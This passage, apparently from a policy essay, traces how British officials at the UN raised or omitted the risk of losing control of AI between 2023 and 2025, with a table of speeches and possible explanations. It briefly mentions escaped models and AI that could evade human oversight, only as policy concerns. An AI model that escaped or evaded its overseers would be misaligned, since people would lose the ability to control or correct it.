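Kariuki could easily have raised the risk. He told the Council with some pride that two Nobel Prizes had gone to British scientists for work on AI, presumably Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. Both had signed the extinction statement that Dowden read to the Assembly. Yann LeCun, one of the two experts who briefed the Council that day, considers the chance of an AI catastrophe to be effectively zero. A debate between these positions would have been useful to the Council, but Kariuki thanked LeCun and congratulated the laureates without mentioning that they disagreed. In June 2023 he had described AI to PassBlue as one of the threats to peace "of tomorrow", but he now asked the Council to approach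 it "decisively and optimistically".

### What remained in September 2025

Lammy, by then deputy prime minister, addressed the Council's next big debate on AI on 24 September 2025. He made larger claims about the technology than any British speaker before him, saying that everyone with a smartphone, "diplomat, peacebuilder, terrorist", now carried superhuman expertise, and that superintelligence was on the horizon.

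The dangers Lammy named were more familiar, including new chemical and biological weapons in the hands of malign actors, disinformation, chatbots that stir up conflict, miscalculation and "unintended escalation". Only escalation might involve a system acting against its operators' wishes, and it could equally mean that a military program does exactly what its operators asked and the other side misreads it. Lammy described superintelligence as able to "act on our behalf", which suggests a system that people control. A listener who knew Dowden's argument could connect superintelligence to loss of control, but Lammy only weakly implied that risk.

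His remedy was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. Resilience helps against misuse, and some of it would also help against an escaped model, because a well-protected computer is harder for a criminal or a model to break into. But it does not keep a model under its developer's control. Lammy did mention two efforts that address that problem, the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, was briefing the Council that day. Both came out of the Bletchley summit and were still part of the British case at the UN, but Lammy did not tell the Council what they had found about loss of control.

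Lammy also spoke in the general debate that week. In *The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation’s rights*, he compared the coming of "super-powerful AI" to an Industrial Revolution compressed into a decade. He talked about heart diagnosis, fraud detection and start-ups in Africa, and wanted countries to "run towards" the opportunity. The dangers he listed included repression, organised crime and Russia's attempts to make other countries' chatbots repeat its propaganda. These are all forms of misuse, and he did not mention loss of control. He welcomed the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, although Britain had asked the UN in April 2023 to avoid new bodies of this kind.

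The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and peace on 31 December 2025, with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. This was the Council's last initiative on AI that year. Britain was not among the four countries, though it is not known whether Slovenia asked it to join.

### Possible reasons for the silence

| Date | Setting | Speaker | Government | Loss of control | Main subjects |
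|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | General debate | Dowden | Conservative | Stated | Frontier AI |
| December 2023 | Informal Council meeting | Woodifield | Conservative | Absent | Disinformation |
| July 2024 | Human Rights Council | British delegation | Conservative | Absent | Human rights |
| September 2024 | Discussion in Geneva | Manley | Labour | Absent | Human rights, digital divide |
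| September 2024 | General debate | Starmer | Labour | Absent | Military AI |
| October 2024 | Security Council | Woodward | Labour | Absent | Disinformation, dual use |
| November 2024 | World Trade Organization | Jones | Labour | Implied at most | Trade, growth |
| December 2024 | Security Council | Kariuki | Labour | Absent | Peacekeeping, capacity-building |
| September 2025 | Security Council | Lammy | Labour | Implied at most | Misuse, escalation |
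| September 2025 | General debate | Lammy | Labour | Absent | Growth, sharing benefits |

The change of government came too late to explain why Britain stopped raising loss of control. Sunak was still prime minister when Woodifield described the summit only in terms of deceptive content, when Britain co-sponsored both resolutions and when its delegation spoke at the Human Rights Council. Cleverly had not stated the risk in July 2023 either. Dowden's speech was the exception, so it may be more useful to ask why Britain raised the risk then than why it stopped. If he raised it mainly to promote the coming summit, British diplomats had less reason to do so once the summit was over. This is an inference from the timing.

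Labour did change the tone. Jones told the World Trade Organization that technology was at the foundation of the government's growth strategy, and Lammy told the Assembly that AI was at "the very heart" of its growth plan. Starmer also said he wanted Britain to move from "the paternalism of the past" to partnership, "listening a lot more – speaking a bit less". He was talking about Britain's conduct in general and did not apply this to AI. But if British diplomats listened to developing countries on AI, they would have heard mostly about access, training and money, which Kariuki offered in December. On domestic law, by contrast, Labour promised more than Sunak had, so its ministers evidently still thought the most powerful models needed special treatment.

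The forum explains some of the speeches well. Other governments had chosen disinformation as the subject of the December 2023 meeting, and a speaker at the Human Rights Council is expected to talk about human rights. The forum does not explain Kariuki's speech, because he spoke at a meeting devoted to AI, just after the secretary-general had raised the question of human oversight. The clearest comparison is between Dowden's speech to the general debate in 2023 and Lammy's in 2025. Both men held the same office and devoted a large part of their speeches to AI, but only Dowden warned that people might lose control of it.

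A division of work between departments may have mattered too. Foreign Office diplomats gave most of the UN speeches, while the technology department ran the summit and the institute. Jones, the only technology minister among the 2024 speakers, came closest to raising loss of control, though one speech is weak evidence. In May 2024, between the two Assembly resolutions, Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where ministers warned of models that could evade human oversight. So the government was still raising the risk, but outside the UN, which would fit its objection in 2023 to the UN duplicating existing work. No published document shows that the government decided to keep loss of control for the summits.

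Deference to the United States is a weaker explanation, at least for 2024. Britain supported the American resolution and praised American leadership in December. But the American speakers in March had used the words "existential" and "catastrophic" when Britain used neither, so a British warning would hardly have embarrassed the Biden administration. Deference is a more plausible explanation for 2025, after both countries had refused to sign the Paris statement. Even then, Lammy talked about superintelligence in front of the Council and cited Bengio's report.
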